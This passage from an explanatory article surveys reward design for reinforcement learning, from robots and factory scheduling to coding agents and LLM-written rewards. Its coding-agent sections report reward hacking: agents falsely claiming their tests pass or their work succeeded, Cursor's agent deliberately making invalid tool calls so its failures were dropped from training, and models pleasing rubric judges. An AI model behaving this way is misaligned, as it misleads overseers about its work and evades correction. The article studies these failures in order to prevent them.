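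In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2025), which used an earlier version of the method, staging made little difference in two situations. Balancing a pole on a cart already requires small actions, so the penalty does not conflict with the task. Other tasks were too hard for the agent to learn even without the penalty. Staging can also fail for less obvious reasons. The 2026 paper cites a three-stage curriculum for self-driving trucks that its developers found largely ineffective.

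Without the smoothness penalty, Schäfer and colleagues' agent learned in simulation to switch between high voltages. Running the first stage without the penalty on the physical device would also cause the wear that the penalty is meant to prevent. They had little to gain from adding the penalty later. In simulation, agents with the penalty from the start reached the required accuracy after an average of 26,000 steps, compared with 40,000 without it, although that difference may be due to chance.

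### Scheduling machines in a factory

In a factory, the unwanted quantities are usually time and money. A company wants orders to move through quickly, arrive on time and cost little. A simple reward for each scheduled order would be

$$r = w_1(1 - \text{wait}) + w_2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{on time}] - w_3\,\text{cost}$$

where the wait is scaled to run from 0 to 1. The weights set an exchange rate between these aims. If the longest possible wait is 100 days and the first two weights are equal, one punctual delivery is worth 100 days of waiting, which may not be what the company had in mind.

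*Optimizing Production Planning and Control* (Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Technical University of Munich, compared 117 reward functions on a scheduling task. Some used waiting time, some on-time delivery and some both. None of the rewards it describes included cost.

The task came from a maker of special machinery, which has to install and test each machine on its shop floor before delivery. The floor has 24 fields, and each machine occupies one, two or four of them during this work. For each order, the agent chooses a place and a starting date. The work takes a fixed time for each order, so the agent can shorten the total time only by reducing the wait. The agent was trained in simulation using the company's records of 10,971 orders.

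Wegmann and colleagues first listed the choices that earlier papers had made, such as whether to reward every step or only the end of an episode. The list allows 1,728 combinations, even before anyone chooses a number. They therefore began with a simple reward and changed one feature at a time. These are some of the results:

| Reward for each order | Average wait | Delivered on time |
|---|---|---|
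| 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on the wait | 16.3 days | 42.7% |
| $(1 - \text{wait})^2$ | about 16 days | about 48% |
| $(1 - \text{mean wait})^3$, the best | 12.8 days | 49.5% |
| Worst results among the published examples | 42.3 days | 13.5% |

The best reward for both aims was based only on the wait. Adding a term for punctual delivery did not make deliveries more punctual. This is plausible because the wait was the only part of the delivery time that the agent controlled, and its length gives more detailed feedback than whether a delivery was on time. The finding may not hold in a factory where some orders are much more urgent than others, since this reward ignores due dates.

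The squared reward improved punctuality but barely changed the average wait, possibly because it favours unequal waits. If two orders each wait half the maximum time, their combined reward is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If one starts at once and the other waits the maximum time, the total is 1, although the average wait is the same. Such a schedule may deliver more orders on time, but the customer at the back of the queue waits much longer. The share of orders delivered on time does not measure how late the remaining orders are.

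Moving part of the reward to the end of the episode reduced performance, and moving all of it there reduced performance further. Stretching the reward's range from 0–1 to 0–16 also reduced performance, even though multiplying every reward by 16 would leave the best policy unchanged. The learning algorithm's settings stayed the same, so this is probably another case of a reward that did not suit the algorithm.

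The gap between the best and worst rewards is large, but the smaller differences are less certain. Wegmann and colleagues picked the best of 117 rewards using the same five sets of orders on which they report its score, so it would probably score somewhat worse on new orders. They also gave the agent slightly different information depending on the reward, which may explain some of the difference between rewards. An agent rewarded for short waits could see the wait of the last order, while one rewarded for punctuality could see the next due date.

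### Enforcing limits outside the reward

Wegmann and colleagues prevented impossible schedules, such as one that puts two machines in the same place, without using a penalty. If the agent tries to use an occupied field, start before the machine arrives or finish after the planning period, the simulation rejects the booking and the agent has to choose again. Every completed booking obeys these rules whatever the reward.

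In one scheduling system, the schedules became much worse when designers added strong penalties for rejected bookings. The penalties could not make the schedules more valid, but they punished an inexperienced agent for trying things. Even without them, a rejected booking wastes a step and delays later rewards, so the agent has some reason to avoid it. Other designers remove forbidden actions from the agent's options in advance, which also avoids the wasted steps.

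The physical beam also had a limit of this kind. The software multiplied the agent's output, a number between −1 and 1, by 24 volts, so the agent could not request more than the motors allow, and engineers did not have to set a penalty for excess voltage. But the limit did not prevent wear. Without the smoothness penalty, the simulated agent still averaged 21.5 volts.

Limits are harder to enforce when they apply to the result of an action, which may appear only later. *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026) studies a simulated reactor in which microorganisms produce penicillin. The controller sets how fast nutrients flow in. The aim is to make as much penicillin as possible in a fixed time, but the concentration of microorganisms must stay below 3.7 moles per litre so that they have enough oxygen. Nutrients added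 now may push the concentration above this limit several minutes later.

The conventional solution is *model predictive control*. At each step, the controller uses a mathematical model of the reactor to predict the next 20 minutes and calculates the feeding plan that produces the most penicillin without breaking the limit. It carries out the first part of the plan, then calculates a new one. The limit is a condition on the plan, so it doesn't need a weight.

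For reinforcement learning, Gerold and colleagues put the limit into the reward as a penalty with a weight of 20. If the penalty is proportional to the excess, exceeding the limit by 0.05 subtracts 1 per step, more than the predictive controller's average reward of 0.77. Exceeding it by 0.01 subtracts only 0.2, so a small excess would be worthwhile if it increased production enough. An engineer who states the limit directly doesn't have to work out at what excess the penalty outweighs the extra production.

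They compared the controllers from 100 different starting conditions:

| Controller | Average return, without penalties | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 116.2 | 0 |
| Neural network trained to imitate it | 96.4 | 3 |
| Same network after reinforcement learning | 108.9 | 0 |

The last row shows the best of 25 trained agents. It broke no limits in these tests, but nothing in its policy prevents it from doing so under other conditions. The imitating network illustrates the risk, since it broke the limit three times even though the controller it learned from never did. This happened because the network copied the controller's actions without doing its calculations.

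Model predictive control needs a good model of the process, and solving the planning problem at every step can be too slow for a complex plant, so engineers try to replace it with a neural network. The plant in this test was simulated, so the result does not show how well the limit would hold if the model were wrong.

Milder preferences still have to be weighed after the limit is removed from the reward. The predictive controller's objective still takes the penicillin concentration and subtracts the square of each change in the feeding rate, to keep the feed smooth. Freitag and colleagues also keep smooth movement and energy use in the reward, because neither has a natural threshold.

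## Language-model agents: passing the tests and behaving well on the way

A coding agent is a language model that works on a computer by itself. Given a request, it writes a short piece of reasoning and a command, reads the command's output, and repeats these steps dozens or hundreds of times. The reward for success is easier to write than in most of the earlier cases because programmers already test software automatically.

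*MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task. The agent has to find every photo in a backup folder that is an exact copy of one in the main folder, move it to a third folder and list it in a report. Each time step is one round of reasoning and command, and the episode ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a step limit. A program then tests the folders and the report, and the terminal reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

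The tests check only the final state of the machine, so an agent that checked its work and one that submitted a lucky first attempt both get a reward of 1. A designer who wants to distinguish them has to add a term to the reward. A program can measure some undesired behaviours, such as using many tokens or issuing invalid commands. Others, such as claiming success without support, usually need a second language model to read the record and judge it.

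### Eight recurring mistakes

Tian and colleagues first measured which mistakes a small agent, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, made most often. They ran it twice on each of 2,017 tasks. A larger model, which was not shown the outcome of the attempt, judged whether an experienced engineer would plausibly take each step. When it flagged a step, it wrote a better one and the attempt continued from there, so an early mistake did not hide later ones. This process identified 12,746 bad steps.

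Another model, Claude Opus 5, sorted the steps by cause. Many were too specific to be useful for training. An agent that learns the correct byte order for one audio file has learned little about other tasks. The researchers kept the types that made up at least 1% of the bad steps, which left eight:

| Mistake | Share of bad steps | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Makes false claims about tests | 15.4% | 46.7% |
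| Repeats unnecessary checks | 11.5% | 42.2% |
| Retries without fixing the cause | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Fails to produce runnable commands | 5.1% | 19.4% |
| Kills processes without checking their identities | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| Treats guesses as facts | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Claims success without verification | 1.7% | 8.9% |
| Prints a binary file as text | 1.4% | 6.9% |

Together they cover 52.1% of the bad steps. In the first type, the agent runs a check that doesn't test what the agent says it tests. In one example, the agent said it would try a program on a score of 1, then gave it an input that scored 7, which it had already tried.

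### Rewarding only clean successes

In MiRL, each training attempt starts just before one of these recorded mistakes. The researchers recreate the situation by rerunning the earlier commands on a fresh machine, and discard the situation if any output differs. This left 219 of 640 situations, from 189 tasks. The agent then continues to the end of the task. A judge reads its first five steps and answers yes or no to whether the agent made that particular mistake.

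If $r_o$ is 1 when the tests pass and $r_e$ is 1 when the agent avoids the mistake, the reward is

$$r = r_o \wedge r_e = r_o - r_o(1 - r_e)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so an attempt earns 1 only if both conditions hold. The right-hand side expresses the same reward using a penalty that applies only to attempts that pass the tests. The penalty is fixed at 1, so there is no weight to set.

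Because of this condition, no attempt scores below zero, however badly the agent behaves. Unlike in the hazard example, trying is therefore never worse than doing nothing. But fewer attempts score above zero. Training compares attempts in groups of 16 from the same starting point, and in 42.2% of the groups every attempt scored zero, so the algorithm had no difference in scores to learn from.

The mix of training situations still requires a choice similar to weighting. Tian and colleagues sampled 80 situations for each mistake, although the most common mistake occurred eleven times as often as the rarest.

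They also trained an agent with a weighted reward as a baseline. For each task, a language model writes a *rubric*, a list of 7 to 20 criteria such as checking that a service responds after its settings change. Common pitfalls appear as criteria with negative weights. A judge reads the whole attempt and gives it a single rating from 1 to 10, so the weights on the criteria only guide its judgement. The reward is

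$$r = w\,r_o + (1-w)\,\frac{\text{rating} - 1}{9}$$

The model that writes the rubric also sets $w$ for each task, between 0.5 and 1, with higher values when the tests cover everything that matters. At $w = 0.7$, a careless success rated 4 earns 0.8, a success with the top rating earns 1, and a failure with the top rating earns 0.3. Since $w$ is at least 0.5, no failure can outscore a success, which avoids the ordering mistake that Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards. With this reward, only 0.13% of groups had no successful or partly rewarded attempt.

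### What the behaviour reward added

Terminal-Bench Lite and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are sets of 100 and 89 command-line tasks. Tian and colleagues started from an existing training recipe, TMax, on 189 random tasks, and added the parts of their method one at a time:

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks, rewarded for passing the tests | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| Tasks where the mistakes occur | 37.4% | 16.5% |
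| Same tasks, starting just before a mistake | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| Same, with the behaviour reward | 51.8% | 21.3% |

Adding the behaviour reward raised the share of tasks solved, even though it only made the overall reward stricter. This may be because an agent that submits unchecked work sometimes passes by luck, and rewarding those passes encourages a habit that causes failures on other tasks.

The agent trained with the rubric scored 47.6% on the first benchmark. TMax-4B, trained with the original recipe on a pool of 14,600 tasks, scored 47.4% on the first and 20.6% on the second. MiRL used 35% as many attempts as TMax-4B. However, the researchers used Terminal-Bench Lite to choose which saved version of each agent to report, so scores on that benchmark are probably a little high. They also trained each agent only once. When they repeated the second benchmark 16 times, MiRL averaged 21.1%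 and TMax-4B 20.2%, a difference about as large as the noise.

These results don't settle whether combining the criteria with "and" is better than a weighted sum, because the rubric agent trained on different tasks, started each one from the beginning, and had a judge that was given a different question. Tian and colleagues also say they mainly tried one combination.

The mistakes became rarer. In situations the agent had not trained on, its rate of false claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1%. TMax-4B, whose reward did not account for behaviour, still had a rate of 22.5% and printed binary files about five times as often as the untrained model.

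The researchers measured only four of the eight mistakes. Two of the others are making unnecessary checks and claiming success without verification, and an agent that avoids the first by checking less is more likely to make the second. The judge looks for only one mistake in each attempt, so it would not detect that one had replaced the other.

### Charging for length

Large laboratories also add simpler terms to the reward, most often a penalty on length. Language models tend to write longer reasoning as training goes on. This improves their answers, but users wait longer and each answer costs more to generate.

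The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the model answer each problem several times and compares the lengths. For answer $i$, it computes

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\text{length}_i - \text{shortest}}{\text{longest} - \text{shortest}}$$

A correct answer earns $\lambda_i$. A wrong one earns $\lambda_i$ if that is negative and 0 otherwise. Training multiplies this by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. With four answers of different lengths, the length terms would be:

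| Tokens | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If a correct answer is worth 1, the longest correct answer still scores higher than any wrong one as long as the weight is below 2. But the formula doesn't account for how much the answers differ in length. If the four answers ranged from 5,000 to 5,010 tokens, the reward gap between the shortest and the longest would be the same.

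When every answer to a problem is wrong, this reward discourages only length, even though the model may need to think longer. This may help explain why the penalty slowed early training in Moonshot's preliminary experiments. Moonshot describes its remedy as a gradual warm-up, but the procedure it reports switches from training without the penalty to training with a constant one. Freitag and colleagues later tested this staged approach on robots.

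*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to the correctness reward often makes models worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. Several 2026 systems address this.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by $s^\gamma$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that solved the problem. With $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer to a problem the model solves a quarter of the time gets a quarter of the usual penalty. An answer that reaches the maximum length without finishing always gets the full penalty, so the model can't benefit from using all the length it is allowed.

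*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, charges only successful attempts, as MiRL does. An attempt that uses $n$ tokens, with $N$ of them free, earns

$$1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) \quad \text{for } n > N$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ (an invented value), each doubling beyond the free amount subtracts about 0.07, whether from 10,000 tokens to 20,000 or from 100,000 to 200,000. A failed attempt earns 0 regardless of its length, so the agent loses nothing by persisting with a hard task.

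Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a similar curve for its own agent. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) defines the penalty as

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $k$ and $q$ set the curvature. The cost of a little more effort is the slope of this curve, $(1+kx)^{-q}$. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, an extra unit of effort costs 1 at the start of a task and only 0.1 after 99 units. One more command is a noticeable delay on a quick edit, but hardly matters in a job with hundreds of them. The effort $x$ is itself a weighted sum of six quantities, including thinking tokens, tool calls and turns, so engineers have more weights to choose. Under this penalty, the agent learned to make several tool calls at the same time.

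Moonshot has also changed its method. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that models trained under a rigid token budget often can't make use of a larger one later, and cut their reasoning short on hard problems. Its solution, Toggle, alternates between training with a budget and training without one. In the budgeted phase, if the model already solves a problem often enough, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits a budget based on the lengths of earlier correct answers. In tests on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, Toggle cut token use by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of performance.

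Counting tokens doesn't show whether the agent used them well. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) points out that earlier methods overlook unproductive turns, which account for much of the waste in long programming tasks.

### Keeping to one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose predecessor mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. The developers added a *language-consistency reward*, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, to the final reward with an effective weight of 1. If a correct answer also earns 1, a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language scores 1, and a correct answer with half its reasoning in that language scores 1.5.

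The term made the reasoning easier to read, but in the developers' comparison coding scores fell slightly, while mathematics scores stayed about the same. The developers kept the term because people preferred the result.

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) later found that a model could get rewards of this type with a very short answer. The bonus it tested, 0.5 for reasoning mostly in the target language, therefore required a minimum length. In its experiments with Korean mathematics problems, three interventions, two of which were added rewards, raised the share of target-language words from 0.3% to between 82% and 88%.

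Reward terms that discourage mixing languages are still in use. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese, rewarding it for matching the meaning of a reference translation. Without the language term, the model often mixed the two languages. Adding a third term, for matching the reference's exact wording, made the translations worse.

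### Charging one step or the whole attempt

In most of these methods, the attempt gets one total score, and training applies that score to every step in it. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task. Two fail, one passes cleanly and one passes with a single bad command among 200. Training subtracts the group's average from each score, then makes the steps of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely:

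| Attempt | Penalty of 0.01: score | Relative to average | MiRL's rule: score | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes cleanly | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Passes with a bad command | 0.99 | +0.49 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Fails (two attempts) | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |

With the small penalty, training makes the bad command more likely, because it belongs to a successful attempt. The strict rule makes it less likely, along with the 199 good commands around it. Either way, it takes many attempts to separate the bad command from the rest, which is the *credit assignment* problem. MiRL reduces this problem by starting every attempt in the group just before the mistake, so that the attempts differ only from that step onward.

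The alternative is to penalise each bad step where it happens, which is more precise but requires someone to judge the step without knowing where it leads. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* argues against this for reasoning, because a model that takes a wrong turn, notices and recovers has practised a useful skill. Penalising the wrong turn would discourage the model from exploring, while a reward based only on the final answer leaves it free to do so.

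*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared the two approaches for length, using a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. These are averages over six benchmarks:

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, with a length penalty on the whole attempt | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Final answer and individual steps, no length penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
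| Same, with a fixed penalty per step | 42.7% | 2,930 |
| Same, with an adaptive penalty | 46.5% | 4,367 |

The fixed penalty per step more than halved the output length but cancelled the accuracy gained from rewarding steps. On a set of hard competition problems, accuracy fell from 32.5% to 25.2%. The adaptive penalty saved fewer tokens but did not reduce accuracy on average. These results are for reasoning steps and may not apply to an agent's commands, since a bad command can do damage that later steps cannot repair.

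Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct one step without a numerical penalty. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, training inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to call the missing tool. For that turn only, training then moves the probabilities the model produces without the hint towards those it produces with the hint. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole attempt. A person or program must find the bad turn and write a useful hint.

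### Learning to please the judge

When a language model judges an agent's behaviour, the agent can improve its score by exploiting the judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias (for example, a preference for long answers) and random noise. Training raises this sum, and the bias term may be easier to raise than true quality.

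*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a related problem in a model trained on medical questions, which is not an agent task. A panel of three leading models compared its answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. If both figures cover the same questions, the verdict flipped on at least 64% of them. The judges had applied the rubric competently, but the rubric listed things a good answer should include, and the trained model had learned to include them while becoming less precise, relevant and concise. A better judge would not have fixed this, because the rubric gave no weight to those three qualities.

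*DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar divergence. When the reward included a learned model of human preferences, it kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The developers therefore used the preference model only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, Moonshot adds judges' scores to the verified outcome for coding agents, and uses several rubrics so that the agent can't adapt to a single one.

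To detect the problem, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regularly scores the agent with a second, stronger judge from another model family. A judge that is always too generous raises its scores by a constant amount, which can't explain why one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. Tian and colleagues made a simpler check with a second judge, under which false claims about tests fell from 29.8% to 11.7%. The two judges were about 3 points apart before training and 4 points apart afterwards, which suggests the agent did not merely learn to satisfy its own judge. However, both judges used the same definition of the mistake, so they could miss the same cases. The tests provide a separate check. They showed that the agent solved more tasks, which it probably would not have done if it had only looked careful.

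An agent can also avoid a penalty by getting its failures excluded from training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training Cursor's agent on the reactions of real users. At first they discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and the agent learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

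Later, part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made to users' code. The agent learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward did not limit how often the agent asked, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. This is a form of the do-nothing policy. Jackson and colleagues noticed the fall because they tracked the editing rate separately from the reward, and they changed the reward to stabilise that rate.

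## Rewards written by language models: what automation fixes and what it leaves

A language model can also write the reward function itself. The engineer describes the task in words, and a program runs the cycle of writing, training and checking that Roy and colleagues described at Ubisoft. The best-known version is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, compares Eureka with its successors and divides the cycle into steps:

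1. A language model reads a description of the task and of the simulator, often including its source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. The system checks that each program runs. Some systems also check that it scores recorded successes above recorded failures.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward function.
4. The system scores the trained policies. Eureka uses the task metric for this.
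5. The system keeps the reward function that produced the best policy. It tells the language model how the value of each term changed during training, and the model writes the next batch.

In one Eureka run, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions from the same description. After a million training steps on each, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never did, so an engineer who asked for only one reward function could have received one that failed completely.

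Most of the reward functions are still weighted sums, and the language model chooses the weights. In later rounds it mainly adjusts those weights and makes few large changes to the terms. *A Bird's-Eye View* suggests that this is why extra rounds bring diminishing returns.

The same paper measured how far the written rewards were from the ones supplied with the test environments, ignoring differences that amount to potential-based shaping. The written rewards were much closer to the supplied ones than random rewards were, but they did not generally get closer over five rounds, and the closer ones did not train better policies. One reason to expect this is that the reward that best trained Singh and colleagues' hungry animal was not a copy of the task metric. The loop picks whichever reward worked best with one learning algorithm, so it can also produce the overfitting that Booth and colleagues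 found in rewards designed by people.

### Thirty design choices, four clear benefits

Researchers have proposed many variations on Eureka, usually testing each on different tasks with different training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 methods in one program so that they can share everything except the choices that distinguish them. The paper compares six of these methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward function. For five of the six, each search trained 40 policies.

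REvolve, which breeds new reward functions from several separate populations, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest. CARD trained only about a tenth as much as the others and did worse, but by less than the researchers expected.

They then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in up to three methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

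- judging each reward by the saved policy with the highest return during training, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking reward functions by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its own work

Adding reward engineering tips or the simulator's source code to the prompt had no clear benefit. The study used nine tasks, so it could have missed small benefits, but it suggests that a method's extra components often matter less than its original paper implies.

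The researchers also built two methods by adding simple choices to an existing one. They stopped after trying 24 configurations on four tasks, and the two methods ranked first and second overall, even with those four tasks excluded. None of the older methods received similar tuning, so the ranking is better evidence for the value of a small search than for these two designs.

Feedback between rounds helped mainly on hard tasks. When Eureka was limited to 16 reward functions, having the model write them all at once worked about as well on seven of ten robot arm tasks as having it revise a single one 15 times. On the other three, writing them all at once gave the worst results.

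### Small bonuses that drown out success

Language models make some of the same mistakes as human designers. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied agents in small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Without shaping, agents succeeded in 2.3% of attempts, so the researchers asked a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write shaping rewards.

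One of its reward functions added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*, where small per-step bonuses add up until they outweigh the reward for success.

This is the same problem as a per-step bonus that makes stalling worthwhile. The discount factor here was 0.99. Suppose that the goal is worth 1, that an episode lasts up to 500 steps, and that two moves in three are forward moves, whether the agent is circling or heading for the goal. (These three figures are assumptions.) The two policies then have these returns:

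| Policy | Goal reward | Forward bonuses | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task in 30 steps | 0.74 | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| Walk in circles for 500 steps | 0 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

Circling is the better policy unless the bonus is below about 0.015. An untrained agent is even more likely to circle, because it collects the bonus from its first step and may not reach the goal for thousands of episodes. The simplest fix is to reward each milestone, such as picking up the key, only once.

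Wang and colleagues tried to automate the repair. Their system trains an agent on the new reward for 500 episodes. If the average return is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the system warns the language model that the agent may be collecting shaping rewards without finishing the task. The model can revise the reward up to three times.

These revisions raised average success on DoorKey to 97.6%, from 58.3% when the model wrote the reward once. A reward written by a person reached 100%. On a second task, KeyCorridor, the revisions raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%, and the human-written reward reached 29.2%.

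However, the revising model had also received a list of common mistakes, which included adding per-step bonuses. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison, in which the prompt for the first attempt included the same advice and a full description of the environment. Revision changed the average success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 points across three language models and both tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the original gain may have come from warning the model about flooding in advance, which takes almost no effort.

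The automatic warning can also be wrong. Simulated walking and hopping tasks have no point at which the robot succeeds, so the system recorded a success rate of zero alongside returns of around 2,000. It warned of reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. On the hopping task, the final policies had an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the simulator's own reward for the same total number of episodes. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with one based on whether returns were falling or had stalled. This stopped the false alarms, but performance on the hopping task did not improve.

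### Writing a reward for Gran Turismo

The experiment in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* was a harder test, because Sony had already spent years on a hand-made reward for GT Sophy. The researchers gave GPT-4o a list of the variables the game reports and told it that the agent should "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions. A filter based on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient kept five, and the researchers trained an agent with each. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, to choose a winner. One of the researchers watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round. The filter probably contributed little, since it needed about 100 comparisons to be reliable and each run produced only 40.

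The researchers repeated the whole process ten times and did the same with two simpler versions. In one, GPT-4o wrote a single reward per round, so there was nothing to filter or compare. In the other, a language model instead of a person wrote the comments.

| Version | Met the conduct limits | Finished higher than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
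| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments seem to have mattered most for conduct. With them, 18 of 20 final agents met the limits, compared with 3 of 10 without. The person had to comment on only one agent per round, but they were a member of the research team and brought expert knowledge.

Each agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. The researchers measured its conduct by the time it spent touching other cars and the time it spent off course. To set a limit for each measure, they trained five new GT Sophy agents with the hand-made reward and took the worst value among them. They counted any agent that exceeded either limit as finishing last.

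As they acknowledge, this favours GT Sophy, because the five agents that set the limits could not exceed them. A sixth agent trained in the same way would have had a one-in-six chance of exceeding each limit. A written reward could therefore produce an agent that is as clean as a typical GT Sophy but is still placed last. The measures also can't distinguish a collision the agent caused from one it suffered, a distinction Sony's engineers found hard to write down.

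The search replaced human work with computation. It trained 20 agents for a fifth of the usual time each, equivalent to four full training runs, and then trained the final agent in full. A full run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations, though the agents within a round can train at the same time.

### The weights remained the hard part

GPT-4o mostly chose the same kinds of terms as Sony's engineers. All 200 reward functions that the researchers examined had terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track. In 55% of them, the agent also earned a reward for staying near the centre line, which is the sort of driving tip that Knox and colleagues advise keeping out of the true reward. Some collision terms rewarded continuous safe driving, and a parked car might also earn that reward.

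The researchers then tested how much the written rewards differed. They adjusted only the weights in the other rewards to match the best one, which had beaten GT Sophy, as closely as possible. After the adjustment, their average correlation with the best reward was almost 1. So the poor reward functions already had nearly all the right components and differed from the best one largely in their weights.

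GPT-4o had set those weights while writing the code, and nothing in the system tuned them separately. The researchers describe better weight tuning as an open problem. When they retrained agents on two poor rewards with the adjusted weights, one improved, while the other finished higher but collided more often. Such a difference may not show up in a near-perfect correlation, because collisions take up few time steps and a poor match there barely changes the average.

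An automated loop could use a language model to choose the reward terms and an ordinary optimiser, such as the one Dierkes and colleagues used for the table-wiping robot, to set the numbers. But an optimiser needs a score, and Sony's researchers deliberately did without one during the search because sportsmanship is hard to measure.

### High scores for strange movement

Even a task's own score may reward the wrong behaviour. Two members of the BIRD team checked this by rating 257 video clips of trained robots on whether the robot had completed the task and whether it moved as they would expect. They did not know which method had produced each clip. The table compares their ranking of the clips for completion with the ranking given by the benchmarks' scores. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

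| Tasks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Robot arm moving objects | 0.78 |
| Simple walking, balancing and reaching | 0.57 |
| Robot arm caring for a patient | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.26 |
| All clips | 0.58 |

For the care tasks, the raters' judgements were more favourable than the scores. The arm often reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the video didn't show whether the tool was touching the right place. For the humanoids, the raters were much harsher than the scores. The walking reward depends on staying upright, moving forwards at about 1 metre per second and using little effort, and a robot can do all this without walking normally.

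Raters judged 67 learned humanoid policies, 9 of which earned more than 75% of the reference reward supplied with the benchmark. The raters found all 9 unnatural. To check whether this was an accident of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a similar reward. A better reward-writing method would not fix this, because the fault is in the score that the method is designed to raise.

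The worst case came from a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. It did well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of a 300-kilogram object. It scored poorly on the benchmark's second reward, which represents the patient's preferences.

The study was small, and its raters knew its purpose and were more familiar with the tasks than most people. They agreed well on completion (correlation 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54), based on about 20 clips that both of them rated. The estimate for the care tasks could be anywhere from 0 to 0.76. Across all the tasks, only 11 of the 75 clips that the raters considered successful looked clearly unnatural. But a few examples are enough to show that a score can be exploited, and the two hand-written humanoid policies would show this even without raters.

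### Asking a vision model to judge

A vision model can judge a robot's behaviour when nobody can write a good score for it. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, RDA. It divides the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward function with terms for each. After training, a vision model rates each subtask as failed, partly done or done, based on recordings of the policy. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average rating and uses the vision model's explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code.

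In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target with both hands. A reward written by Eureka produced a robot that threw the package to the target, which counted as a success. RDA's first reward had 12 weighted terms, and the robot it trained leaned on the box with its body. The vision model noticed that the hands were barely touching the box, and RDA rewrote the term for pushing:

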